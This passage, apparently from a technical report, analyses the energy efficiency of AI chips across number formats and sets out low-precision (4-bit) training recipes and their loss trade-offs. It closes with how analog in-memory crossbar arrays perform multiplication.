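The power ratings for the two Blackwell chips come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Rubin is NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell. Its speeds are those NVIDIA lists for training, with the INT8 figure taken from a specification table published by Wccftech. Its power rating is the least certain entry because it comes from AgentWiki, a secondary source that gives one rating for an efficient mode and another for a fast one.

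Google's TPUs are the main alternative to NVIDIA's chips for large training runs. Epoch AI's hardware list gives a BF16 peak of 0.92 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the TPU v6e, announced in 2024, which is slightly less than the H100's peak. The list has no power figure from which to calculate the v6e's efficiency.

Dividing speed by power gives the efficiency of each chip, in units of 10¹² operations per joule:

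| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | none | 2.8 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 0.12 |
| Rubin | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 | 0.11–0.14 |

On the H100 and Blackwell, each halving of the bits exactly doubles efficiency. If efficiency followed the size of the multiplier, it would rise about fourfold. Efficiency would also double on a chip that moved the same number of bits per clock cycle in every format, since twice as many numbers fit when each is half as long. From BF16 to FP4 on Blackwell, the number of partial products falls 16-fold, but rated efficiency rises only fourfold.

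The newer chips depart from the factor of two. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. These larger gains reflect NVIDIA's design choices. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA sacrificed INT8 and FP64 speed on Blackwell Ultra to increase FP4 speed. The chip's INT8 rate is a thirtieth of Blackwell's and a fifteenth of its own BF16 rate. The circuit model of Chen and colleagues gave integers a 37% energy advantage over floating point at 8 bits, but that advantage is of no use on a chip with so few integer circuits.

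In the 16-bit column, efficiency barely improves after Blackwell. Blackwell Ultra has the same BF16 speed as Blackwell but a higher power rating, so its rated BF16 efficiency is 14% lower. Rubin's is about the same as Blackwell's or somewhat lower, depending on the power setting.

All these figures assume that a chip draws its maximum power in every format. If FP4 multiplication drew less power than BF16, its energy advantage would be larger than the table shows. A slower chip can also be more energy-efficient if its power rating is low enough. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Meta's MTIA chip reaches up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in FP16, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. The MTIA is less than a fifth as fast, so a developer would need more than five times as many chips to match the H100's peak.

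Programs also run below the rated speeds, and the shortfall varies by format. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) timed matrix multiplications on three Blackwell-generation GPUs. Most low-precision multiplications reached at least half of the rated peak, but FP4 on the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, reached less than a third with one software library and about half with another. At half the rated speed and full power, an FP4 operation on Blackwell Ultra would take 0.19 pJ instead of 0.09 pJ.

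### Formats without their own circuits

Apple's software supports FP8 and FP4 on its M5 chips, but the hardware gains no speed from them. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (Kang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) measured matrix multiplication on the GPU of an M5 Max after an operating system update added the two formats. The tests used small integers that every format can represent, so that each computed the same product, and alternated between formats to keep changes in clock speed from distorting the comparison. The table gives speeds relative to FP16 and omits one matrix shape for which the FP16 baseline slowed down.

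| Format of both inputs | Speed relative to FP16 |
|---|---|
| INT8 | 1.91–1.97 |
| FP8 | 0.97–1.00 |
| FP4 | 0.78–0.85 |
| MXFP4 (FP4 with block scaling) | 0.27–0.31 |

FP4 is slower than FP16 even though its numbers are a quarter as long, probably because the chip converts FP4 inputs to a wider format before multiplying. Kang and colleagues explain the chip's slow multiplication of floating-point numbers by integers the same way. They measured speed, not energy, but if the power draw stayed the same, FP4 would use 18–28% more energy per operation than FP16, and MXFP4 more than three times as much.

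Short formats can still reduce memory use and data movement on such a chip. Kang and colleagues store weights in about 4 bits and expand them to INT8 for multiplication. A doubled FP4 value is at most 12, so multiplying it by a block scale factor between 1 and 10 gives at most 120, which fits in 8 bits. The chip then does the arithmetic on its INT8 circuits and rescales each result only once.

With this method, a complete layer can lose some or all of the circuit's speed advantage. INT8 multiplication alone is nearly twice as fast as FP16 on the M5 Max. When Kang and colleagues include the time to quantize the activations, unpack the weights and rescale the results, the layer is 1.36 to 1.51 times as fast as with 16-bit weights. On NVIDIA's older A100, the same method ranged from 30% slower than FP16 for a small batch of tokens to 17% faster for one of the largest matrices.

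Even a chip with fast FP4 circuits may run some 4-bit arithmetic at the 8-bit rate. The Blackwell GPUs that Mazumder and colleagues tested carry out a 4-bit integer multiplication as two 8-bit ones. The ordinary instruction for floating-point matrices also runs FP4 at the FP8 rate, and only the instruction with block scaling reaches the full FP4 rate. Mazumder and colleagues did not need scale factors, so they used the block-scaling instruction and set every scale factor to 1.

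### From the chip to the whole facility

A chip also needs a server, a network and a cooling system, all of which use power. Shankar and Reuther compared accelerators from Google, NVIDIA and Graphcore with the servers and racks that contained them. Energy per operation rose from chip to server to rack, regardless of the design or manufacturing process. This increase was about an order of magnitude smaller than the differences between architectures.

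Epoch AI estimates each step for a modern AI data center at peak operation. It takes the server and network figures from NVIDIA's GB200 designs and the cooling and power-loss figure from two industry estimates.

| Part of the facility | Power relative to the previous level | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1 | 41% |
| Rest of the servers, including CPUs and storage | 1.53 | 22% |
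| Network switches and management computers | 1.14 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and power losses | 1.4 | 29% |

Multiplying the three factors gives a facility overhead of 2.44. The reference run uses 2.5, which comes from rounding the chips' share of facility power to 40%. A real site could differ considerably, especially in cooling. Epoch AI notes that efficiency can vary by a factor of two between air-cooled and water-cooled chillers.

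Applied to Blackwell's rated peak, these factors give the following energy per operation:

| Scale | BF16 (pJ) | FP8 (pJ) | FP4 (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Server | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| All computing equipment | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Whole facility | 1.17 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The overhead from servers, network and cooling multiplies the energy in every format by the same factor, so FP4 keeps its fourfold advantage over BF16. A run that finishes in a quarter of the time needs that equipment for only a quarter as long. A saving in the arithmetic circuits therefore reduces the run's electricity use by the same proportion, provided that it also shortens the run by that proportion.

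A shorter number format usually speeds up a training run by less than it speeds up the multiplications, because only part of the run's time goes to multiplications that can use the format. Suppose those multiplications take 80% of a BF16 run and FP4 makes them four times as fast. They then take 20% of the original time, and the other work still takes 20%, so the run is 2.5 times as fast. If the multiplications take 90% of the time, the run is about 3.1 times as fast. The energy saving will be similar if power stays roughly constant, though chips may draw less power while waiting for data.

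NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt facility list 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in FP4 training, 7 × 10²⁰ in FP8 and 1.6 × 10²⁰ in BF16. Dividing these rates by 100 megawatts gives 1.4 × 10¹³, 7 × 10¹² and 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The FP4 figure is about four times Blackwell's facility-level efficiency in the table above.

The comparison probably makes Rubin look better than it is. The site has only 2.5 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling and everything else, but the chip alone may be rated at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. With Epoch AI's overhead factor, 100 megawatts would support only about 18,000 to 23,000 chips at full power. NVIDIA may be assuming that the chips draw less than their maximum, or that the servers and cooling are more efficient than Epoch AI estimates. The 100 megawatts might also exclude some of the overhead. In any case, the speeds are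 rated peaks, and a training run would reach only part of them.

### Narrower formats and better hardware

Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by about 40% a year, doubling every two years. Part of the progress in AI hardware comes from using shorter number formats, which matters for forecasts because a developer can switch from 16 bits to 8 only once.

Measuring every chip in the same format isolates the second part. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), FP32 efficiency doubled every 3.0 years among GPUs used for machine learning, or about 26% growth a year. The study covers a broader set of chips than the 40% trend, so not all of the gap between the two rates can be attributed to narrower formats.

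The same study compared different formats on the same chip. On average, GPUs were about 8 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, 13 times as fast in INT8 and 18 times as fast in INT4. If power stayed the same, the eightfold gain from FP16 would equal nine years of progress at the FP32 rate.

Most of that gain does not come from the shorter numbers, however. FP16 and the integer formats ran on tensor cores, the circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, while FP32 ran on general-purpose circuits. Epoch AI's hardware list makes it possible to separate the two effects for the H100:

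| Arithmetic on the H100 | Rated speed (10¹² FLOP/s) | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose circuits | 67 | |
| FP16, general-purpose circuits | about 130 | 2 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 990 | 7.5 |

Halving the number of bits doubled the speed, and moving the work to tensor cores multiplied it by another 7.5. On the older V100, the same two steps multiplied speed by about 2 and 4. Tensor cores can perform many MACs for each instruction and each number they read, so their advantage comes partly from the same data reuse that makes large matrix tiles efficient.

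Recent chips already had tensor cores, which makes the effect of narrower formats easier to see. Rubin in FP4 has 11 to 14 times the rated efficiency of the H100 in BF16. How much of this counts as a gain at fixed precision depends on the format that serves as the baseline:

| Baseline format | Gain in that format, H100 to Rubin | Remaining gain from changing formats |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.2–1.6 | 8.75 |
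| FP8 | 2.7–3.4 | 4 |

With BF16 as the baseline, almost all the progress comes from narrower formats. The split between narrower formats and gains within a format is more even if the baseline is FP8, because NVIDIA improved its FP8 circuits much more than its BF16 circuits. A developer who still trains in BF16 would get only the small BF16 gain. Rubin appeared about four years after the H100, and at 40% a year efficiency would have risen 3.8-fold in that time. The FP8 gain is somewhat below this trend and the BF16 gain is far below it, but the gain from switching from BF16 to FP4 is well above it.

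Epoch AI estimates that hardware improvements cut the power needed for training twelvefold in ten years, an efficiency gain of about 28% a year. Including the eightfold reduction from lower precision raises the rate to about 58%. Sustaining the higher rate would require formats to keep shrinking, and a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

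## How few bits training can use

On Blackwell, FP4 offers four times as many rated operations per joule as BF16, but a developer benefits only if the model learns about as much from each operation. Rounding to 4 bits adds an error to almost every number being multiplied, and these errors can build up during training. Developers can now prevent most of the resulting loss in model quality, and NVIDIA has trained a model with 550 billion parameters largely in 4-bit arithmetic. A small loss usually remains, and making up for it can take a lot of extra training.

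### Why training needs more precision than running a model

To run a finished model in 4 bits, a developer rounds each weight once, and the errors then stay fixed. Training changes every weight many thousands of times, usually by tiny amounts, and a coarse format can erase those changes. BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, or about 0.008. If a weight of 1 receives an update of 0.001, the result rounds back to 1, so a thousand such updates leave the weight at 1 when they should have doubled it.

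*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that rounding errors destabilized the training of NVIDIA's largest 4-bit model. The model had two extra modules that predicted later tokens, and each module's error counted for only 5% as much as the error in predicting the next token. To save time, NVIDIA had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Rounding erased most of the extra modules' small contributions, and after about 8 trillion tokens the loss began to climb. Training became stable again after NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and returned to FP32 for these sums.

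Gradients also span a much wider range than 4 bits can cover. The largest FP4 value is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one, so a scale factor that suits the large gradients in a block turns many of the small ones into zeros. Ordinary rounding makes these errors systematic, because a gradient that is always slightly too small rounds to zero at every step. Random errors would partly cancel out.

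*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding a finished model to fewer bits does more damage the more data the model has trained on. The damage was smaller for models trained in low precision.

### One training step in NVFP4

NVIDIA's recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* keeps long-lived quantities in FP32 and uses 4 bits for the inputs to large matrix multiplications. For a typical layer, a training step works as follows:

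1. The optimizer, the program that updates the weights, stores a master copy of them in FP32. The chip makes a temporary NVFP4 copy.
2. In the forward pass, the chip rounds the incoming activations to NVFP4 and multiplies them by the 4-bit weights. It adds up the products in FP32 and passes on the result in BF16 or FP32.
3. In the backward pass, the chip rounds the incoming gradient to NVFP4 and multiplies it by the 4-bit weights to get the activation gradient.
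4. The chip multiplies 4-bit versions of the incoming gradient and the stored activations to get the weight gradient, which it accumulates in FP32.
5. The optimizer updates the master weights in FP32, using running averages that are also in FP32.

All three matrix multiplications therefore run in 4 bits, but the weight updates do not. Embeddings, normalization, the final output layer and the attention calculation stay in BF16 or FP32, as do all the multiplications in a few sensitive layers. An FP8 run has the same structure, except that the inputs to the multiplications are 8-bit. In small experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends NVFP4 to part of the attention calculation. It keeps three of the attention multiplications in BF16 because rounding their inputs caused much larger errors.

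Tensor cores require each scale factor to cover numbers that the multiplication adds together. In the weight matrix, these lie along rows in the forward pass and along columns in the backward pass. With ordinary blocks of 16, the two passes would round the same weight differently, so the gradient would be for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. NVIDIA avoids this by using one scale factor for each 16 × 16 square of weights, though this fits the weights less closely than blocks of 16 do.

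### Three ways to limit rounding errors

Block scaling limits rounding errors best when the scale factor is precise. Suppose a block, shortened here to four numbers, contains 3.375, 0.85, −1.2 and 0.2. To map the largest number to 6, the scale factor should be 3.375 ÷ 6 = 0.5625. NVFP4 can store this factor exactly, but MXFP4 only allows powers of two, so it has to round the factor up to 1.

| Original | Divided by 0.5625 | Nearest FP4 value | Result in NVFP4 | Result in MXFP4 |
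|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.375 | 6 | 6 | 3.375 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 1.51 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 1 |
| −1.2 | −2.13 | −2 | −1.13 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 |

MXFP4 never uses the values 4 and 6 for this block, and it loses the smallest number altogether.

Stochastic rounding removes the bias from rounding gradients. A scaled gradient of 0.2 lies between the FP4 values 0 and 0.5. Rounding to the nearest value always gives 0, but stochastic rounding gives 0.5 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.2. Over 1,000 steps with this gradient, stochastic rounding gives a total of about 200, which is correct, while rounding to the nearest value gives 0. However, stochastic rounding adds noise to each step. NVIDIA uses it only for gradients because using it for weights or activations made a 1.2-billion-parameter model diverge.

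**Hadamard transforms** spread an unusually large number over its neighbors. For four numbers, the transform is

(a, b, c, d) → ½ (a+b+c+d, a−b+c−d, a+b−c−d, a−b−c+d)

Applying the Hadamard transform to both inputs of a dot product does not change the result. Take the activations (9, 1, 1, 1) and the gradients (0, 2, 2, 2), whose dot product is 6. To fit the 9, FP4 needs a scale factor of 1.5. Dividing each 1 by 1.5 gives 0.67, which rounds to 0.5 and scales back to 0.75, so the dot product falls to 4.5. After the transform, the activations are (6, 4, 4, 4) and the gradients are (3, −1, −1, −1). FP4 can represent all these values exactly, so the dot product is 18 − 12 = 6.

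These numbers are unusually favorable, and normally some error remains. NVIDIA transforms 16 numbers at a time and flips some signs at random, so that patterns in the data are less likely to line up with the transform. It does this only in the multiplication that computes the weight gradient. In the other two multiplications, the transform made the 1.2-billion-parameter model slightly worse.

### NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter experiment

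NVIDIA tested the recipe by training the same 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 version kept the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16, or 16% of its linear layers (the layers that do matrix multiplication). Its loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of training. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, was falling.

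| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Commonsense, average | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Code, average | 59.5 | 56.7 |

Most of the scores are close, and NVIDIA suspects that the lower coding score is partly noise. Loss is a more sensitive measure, and it was consistently lower with FP8.

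Starting from a checkpoint at 3.4 trillion tokens, NVIDIA removed stochastic rounding, Hadamard transforms and square weight blocks from its recipe one at a time, and the loss got worse each time. The recipe kept more layers in BF16 than stability required, since training also remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16.

NVIDIA also closed the gap in final loss with its FP8 run by switching to the higher-precision BF16 format at 8.2 trillion tokens, just after the learning rate began to fall. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with only about 6% of all computation in BF16. Most of the lasting increase in loss therefore seems to come from rounding weights and activations in the forward pass, even though gradients need the most elaborate treatment to keep training stable.

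The choice of 4-bit format also affects the final loss. In a test that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, NVFP4 gave a final loss about 1.5% higher than BF16, and MXFP4 gave one about 2.5% higher. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

### When training becomes unstable

Block-scaled formats can fail even at 8 bits. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Anand and Su (2025) describe experiments at Harvard's Kempner Institute with nearly 1,000 language models, trained with up to 5 × 10¹⁹ operations each. Training eventually became unstable with every combination of low-precision weight and activation formats they tried, especially in larger models that trained for longer. Typically, the gradients grew out of control before the loss jumped.

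They traced part of the problem to layer normalization, which rescales activations using learned weights that tend to stay close to 1. Suppose a block of these weights contains 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97. The usual rule for MXFP8 gives the block a scale factor of 1/512, and dividing the weights by it gives about 461, 476 and 497. All of these exceed 448, the E4M3 maximum, so the chip replaces each with 448, and all three weights become 0.875.

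Anand and Su also tried to rescue a small model that reliably failed around step 5,100. Switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it, apparently because accumulated errors had already done permanent damage. The language models trained stably when the researchers kept activations in BF16 or rounded numbers only in the forward pass.

NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run stayed stable over about 14,000 times as many operations as the largest of these models took, so instability is not inevitable. NVIDIA keeps normalization in higher precision and rounds its MX scale factors up so that values don't exceed the format's maximum. Rounding up is probably not enough by itself, since Anand and Su found that raising the scale factor by one step made little difference.

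### Better recipes and larger models

Stochastic rounding removes bias but makes individual errors larger. On normally distributed numbers, its mean squared error in NVFP4 is about 2.6 times that of ordinary rounding, according to *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026). The paper's alternative, MS-EDEN, applies a random Hadamard transform to groups of 128 numbers and rounds the results to the nearest FP4 value. It then adjusts each block's scale factor to cancel the bias. These adjustments are usually too small for an 8-bit scale factor to represent, so the method rounds the scale factors stochastically. Its error is 4% above that of ordinary rounding.

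Quartet II used MS-EDEN and better scale factors in the forward pass to reduce the loss gap to BF16 by 15–25% compared with earlier NVFP4 methods. The models had up to 1.9 billion parameters and were trained on up to 38 billion tokens, with all linear layers running in 4 bits.

That last result did not hold at a larger scale. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared recipes on a dense 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They combined the best parts into a recipe called Mosaic. When every linear layer used NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, both models trained stably for 1 trillion tokens, and their final training losses were within 1.2% (dense) and 0.81% (mixture of experts) of those from BF16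 training. With NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger.

Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Benchmarks were even less useful for telling recipes apart. On the dense model, the Mosaic version scored 7% lower on MMLU-Pro than NVIDIA's recipe, but repeated runs of NVIDIA's recipe differed from one another by nearly 10%.

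MXFP4 training has improved too. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD trained OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS architecture from scratch. They focused on weights near the boundary between two FP4 values. If a scaled master weight drifts between 1.24 and 1.26, its 4-bit copy jumps between 1 and 1.5, so a tiny change in the master weight becomes a large change in the weight the model uses. Every 200 steps, their method finds the weights whose 4-bit copies have moved much more than the master weights and resets those master weights to their rounded values.

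The MXFP4 model needed 20% more steps than BF16 to reach a target loss without this correction, but only 5% more with it. The test used just over 2 billion tokens, far too few to show that the advantage would last. AMD simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on chips that lack it, so the experiment does not show any gain in speed.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA calls the largest demonstration of NVFP4 training so far, has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6 × active parameters × tokens rule. This is nine times as many as the 12-billion-parameter run but 1/150 as many as the reference run. NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers, the attention layers and several other parts in higher precision.

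A complete BF16 run for comparison would have been too expensive, so NVIDIA branched from the 4-bit run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each branch in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit loss was on average less than 0.4% above that of the BF16 branches. This is an indirect comparison with full BF16 training, since the branches started from weights already trained in 4 bits.

The run diverged a second time at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. Switching to BF16 did not help, but resuming from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate did. NVIDIA also cut the planned length to 20 trillion tokens. The failed switch suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause, but it does not rule out damage from earlier rounding. Anand and Su's late rescue attempts could not undo such damage.

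### Counting effective operations

An effective operation is one that reduces the loss as much as a 16-bit (BF16) operation would. If a 4-bit (FP4) run needs 10% more operations than a BF16 run to reach the same loss, each of its operations counts as 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, effective operations. An FP4 run would then need 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations to match a BF16 run of 10²⁷. At Blackwell's rated peak, the chips would use about 133 GWh for the BF16 run and 37 GWh for the FP4 run, so the extra operations reduce FP4's energy advantage only from fourfold to 3.6-fold.

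Most experiments report a loss gap instead of the number of extra operations. Converting one into the other requires a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. The standard form is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other constants come from fitting the equation to many training runs. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. If N and D grow together in the best proportion, the rest of the loss falls as a small power of the number of operations.

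Suppose a BF16 run ends with a loss of 2.0, of which 0.3 is reducible, and the reducible part falls as the number of operations to the power −0.15. A 4-bit run with the same number of operations and a 1% higher loss ends at 2.02, so its reducible loss is 0.32. BF16 could reach that loss with (0.32 ÷ 0.3)^(1/0.15), or 1.54, times fewer operations. If this factor stays the same as the number of operations increases, the 4-bit run needs about 54% more operations to match the BF16 run. By the same calculation, a loss only about 0.2% higher would require 10% more operations.

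The constants in this example are only illustrative, and Kumar and colleagues warn that fitted values vary greatly between studies. But measurements also show that small gaps require substantial extra training. In NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit formats, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. Without its correction for jumping weights, AMD's MXFP4 model had a gap of 0.4% and needed 20% more steps.

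Scaling laws can also include precision directly. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models with integer weights and activations of various widths and found that fewer bits had the same effect as a smaller model. With P bits throughout, the effective number of parameters is roughly

N_eff = N (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. They assume that the cost of an operation is proportional to P. The best precision then depends on γ but not on the size of the run, and they estimate it at 7 to 8 bits. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large.

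A γ of about 4 is consistent with both results. At that value, an 8-bit model keeps 68% of the effective parameters of a 16-bit model at half the cost per operation, and a 4-bit model keeps 27% at a quarter of the cost. For the same money, 8 bits would provide 1.37 times as much effective training as 16 bits, but 4 bits would provide only 1.07 times as much.

These estimates come from small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) that used simple integer rounding in the forward pass alone. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula fits floating-point training poorly. With a better rounding method, *QuEST* (2025) puts the best precision at around 4 bits. The number of effective operations a run performs also depends on the training method, not just the number of bits. *Quartet* (2025), the predecessor of Quartet II, estimates that its method needs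 about 15% fewer parameters and a fifth of the data to reach the same loss as the best earlier 4-bit method.

It is also unclear whether 4-bit operations become more or less effective as training runs grow. In a theoretical model of training with stochastic rounding, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) shows that this depends on where in the calculation the rounding happens. Low precision need not impose a minimum loss if model size and training length keep growing.

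### Rated and measured speedups

In real training, NVIDIA's chips gain far less speed from FP4 than their ratings imply. NVIDIA compared formats on its B200, a Blackwell chip, using models with 8 billion parameters. The last column divides the measured speed by the chip's rated peak. For FP4, that peak is 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to Panferov and colleagues.

| Format | Rated speedup over BF16 | Measured speed (10¹² FLOP/s per chip) | Measured speedup | Share of rated peak |
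|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 1,165 | 1 | 52% |
| MXFP8 | 2 | 1,540 | 1.32 | 34% |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 1,850 | 1.59 | 21% |

NVFP4 is only 20% faster than MXFP8 in this test. A speedup of about 1.59 over BF16 would result if FP4 cut half of the BF16 running time to a quarter and left the other half unchanged. On that assumption, even a chip that runs FP4 at six times its BF16 rate, such as Blackwell Ultra, would reach a speedup of only about 1.7.

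Much of the unaccelerated time goes to preparing the 4-bit numbers. To set the scale factors for NVFP4, the chip must first find the largest value in the entire matrix, which takes a full pass over the data before rounding can start. On a B200, Panferov and colleagues found that this kind of overhead cancelled the speedup for small layers, but layers typical of a 22-billion-parameter model ran up to 2.5 times as fast as in BF16.

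Better software recovers some of the lost time. Hu (*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, 2026) merged the rounding with neighboring calculations so that the chip moves less data, and trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 160 billion tokens. The MXFP4 version was almost twice as fast as BF16 but had the largest loss gap. The table estimates the net gain for three of the runs. The lower estimate of the operations needed assumes 36% more operations for each percentage point of loss, as in NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit formats, and the higher estimate uses the illustrative scaling law.

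| Run | Measured speedup | Loss gap to BF16 | Operations needed, relative to BF16 | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software | 1.47 | 1.34% | 1.5–1.8 | 0.8–1.0 |
| The same, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.3–1.5 | 1.0–1.1 |
| MXFP4, Hu's software | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.9–2.4 | 0.8–1.0 |

By this estimate, none of the three runs gained much over BF16, and two may have done worse. The conversion is rough, but it shows that a larger loss gap can outweigh the speedup.

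Larger models and a late switch to BF16 look more promising. If Nemotron 3 Ultra's 0.4% gap holds and NVFP4 is 1.59 times as fast, the net speedup is 1.3 to 1.4. A run that uses NVFP4 for the first 82% of its tokens and BF16 for the rest would be about 1.44 times as fast as a run entirely in BF16, but only about 8% faster than one entirely in FP8. In the 12-billion-parameter experiment, such a run matched the FP8 loss.

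At the measured speeds, a BF16 run of 10²⁷ operations takes 238 million chip-hours. An NVFP4 run that needs 10% more operations takes 165 million, or 31% fewer. At the rated fourfold speedup, the NVFP4 run would take 66 million. Energy use would fall by about the same proportion as chip-hours if the chips drew equal power in both formats, but NVIDIA's test did not measure power.

### How quickly developers adopt new formats

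New number formats have taken three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Some developers adopted FP16 and BF16 in each format's first two years. Each format reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it will be standard by around 2028. Epoch AI thinks 4-bit training may come next but considers its stability a challenge.

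Epoch AI could identify the training format of only 272 of the 837 notable models it examined, and many prominent recent models are missing because their developers publish few technical details. Since early adopters tend to be among the developers with the largest training runs, FP8 may be more common at the frontier than these data suggest. DeepSeek-V3 trained in FP8, and Anand and Su cite reports that Meta's Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A did too. In 2025, NVIDIA described FP8 training as widely adopted.

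In 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra, both trained with its NVFP4 recipe. Large-scale 4-bit training therefore went from an experiment to released models within about a year, faster than Epoch AI's pattern would suggest for a format that follows FP8. But both models come from the company that designed the format and sells the chips for it.

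## How analog memory arrays multiply, and the energy it takes

In analog in-memory computing, the cells that store the weights also do the multiplying, so the hardware needs no multiplier circuits and does not have to fetch the weights. The multiplication itself can use very little energy. Much of the energy goes to converters at the edges of the array, which turn digital inputs into voltages and the summed currents back into digital numbers.

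### A crossbar step by step

A crossbar is a grid of row and column wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The cells can be resistive memory (RRAM), phase-change memory (PCM) or flash, all of which keep their settings without power. To multiply a matrix by a vector, the array works as follows:

1. Before any computing starts, a programming circuit sets the conductance G of each cell in proportion to one weight. Conductance is the inverse of resistance, and its unit is the siemens.
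2. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) on each row turns one input number into a voltage V. Some designs keep the voltage fixed and vary the length or number of pulses.
3. Each cell passes a current I = GV, by Ohm's law. This current represents the product of a weight and an input.
4. The currents from all the cells in a column add up on the column wire, by Kirchhoff's current law.
5. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column turns the total current, or the charge it delivers during the pulse, into a digital number.

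Conductance cannot be negative, so a signed weight often takes two cells on separate column wires, and the circuit subtracts one column's current from the other's. Suppose a layer should compute y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂ for the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. Let one unit of weight be 10 microsiemens (µS) and one unit of input be 0.1 volts, so one unit of output is 1 microampere (µA).

| Row | Voltage | y₁, plus | y₁, minus | y₂, plus | y₂, minus |
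|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.3 V | 20 µS, 6 µA | 0 | 0 | 30 µS, 9 µA |
| x₂ | 0.2 V | 0 | 10 µS, 2 µA | 40 µS, 8 µA | 0 |
| Column total | | 6 µA | 2 µA | 8 µA | 9 µA |

Subtracting the minus columns gives 4 µA and −1 µA, so y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −1. An array with hundreds of rows and columns also computes all its products at once.

Inputs can be negative too. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a flash array from IBM and the memory maker Micron that gives each weight two rows as well as two columns. The chip drives one row for a positive input and the other for a negative one, so each weight occupies four cells.

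Most layers of a large model are too big for one array, so the chip splits their weights across many arrays, digitizes each array's partial sum, and adds the partial sums digitally. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) describes three sources of error. The DAC rounds the inputs and clips any that exceed its range. The cells hold slightly wrong conductances, which also drift over time. The ADC then rounds and clips each partial sum, whereas a digital chip would normally keep it in a wide accumulator.

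### The energy of one pass

Each pass through an array of R rows and C columns performs R × C MACs. It takes one DAC conversion per row and one ADC conversion per column, so the total energy is

R × C × cell energy + R × DAC energy + C × ADC energy

Dividing by R × C gives

energy per MAC = cell energy + DAC energy ÷ C + ADC energy ÷ R

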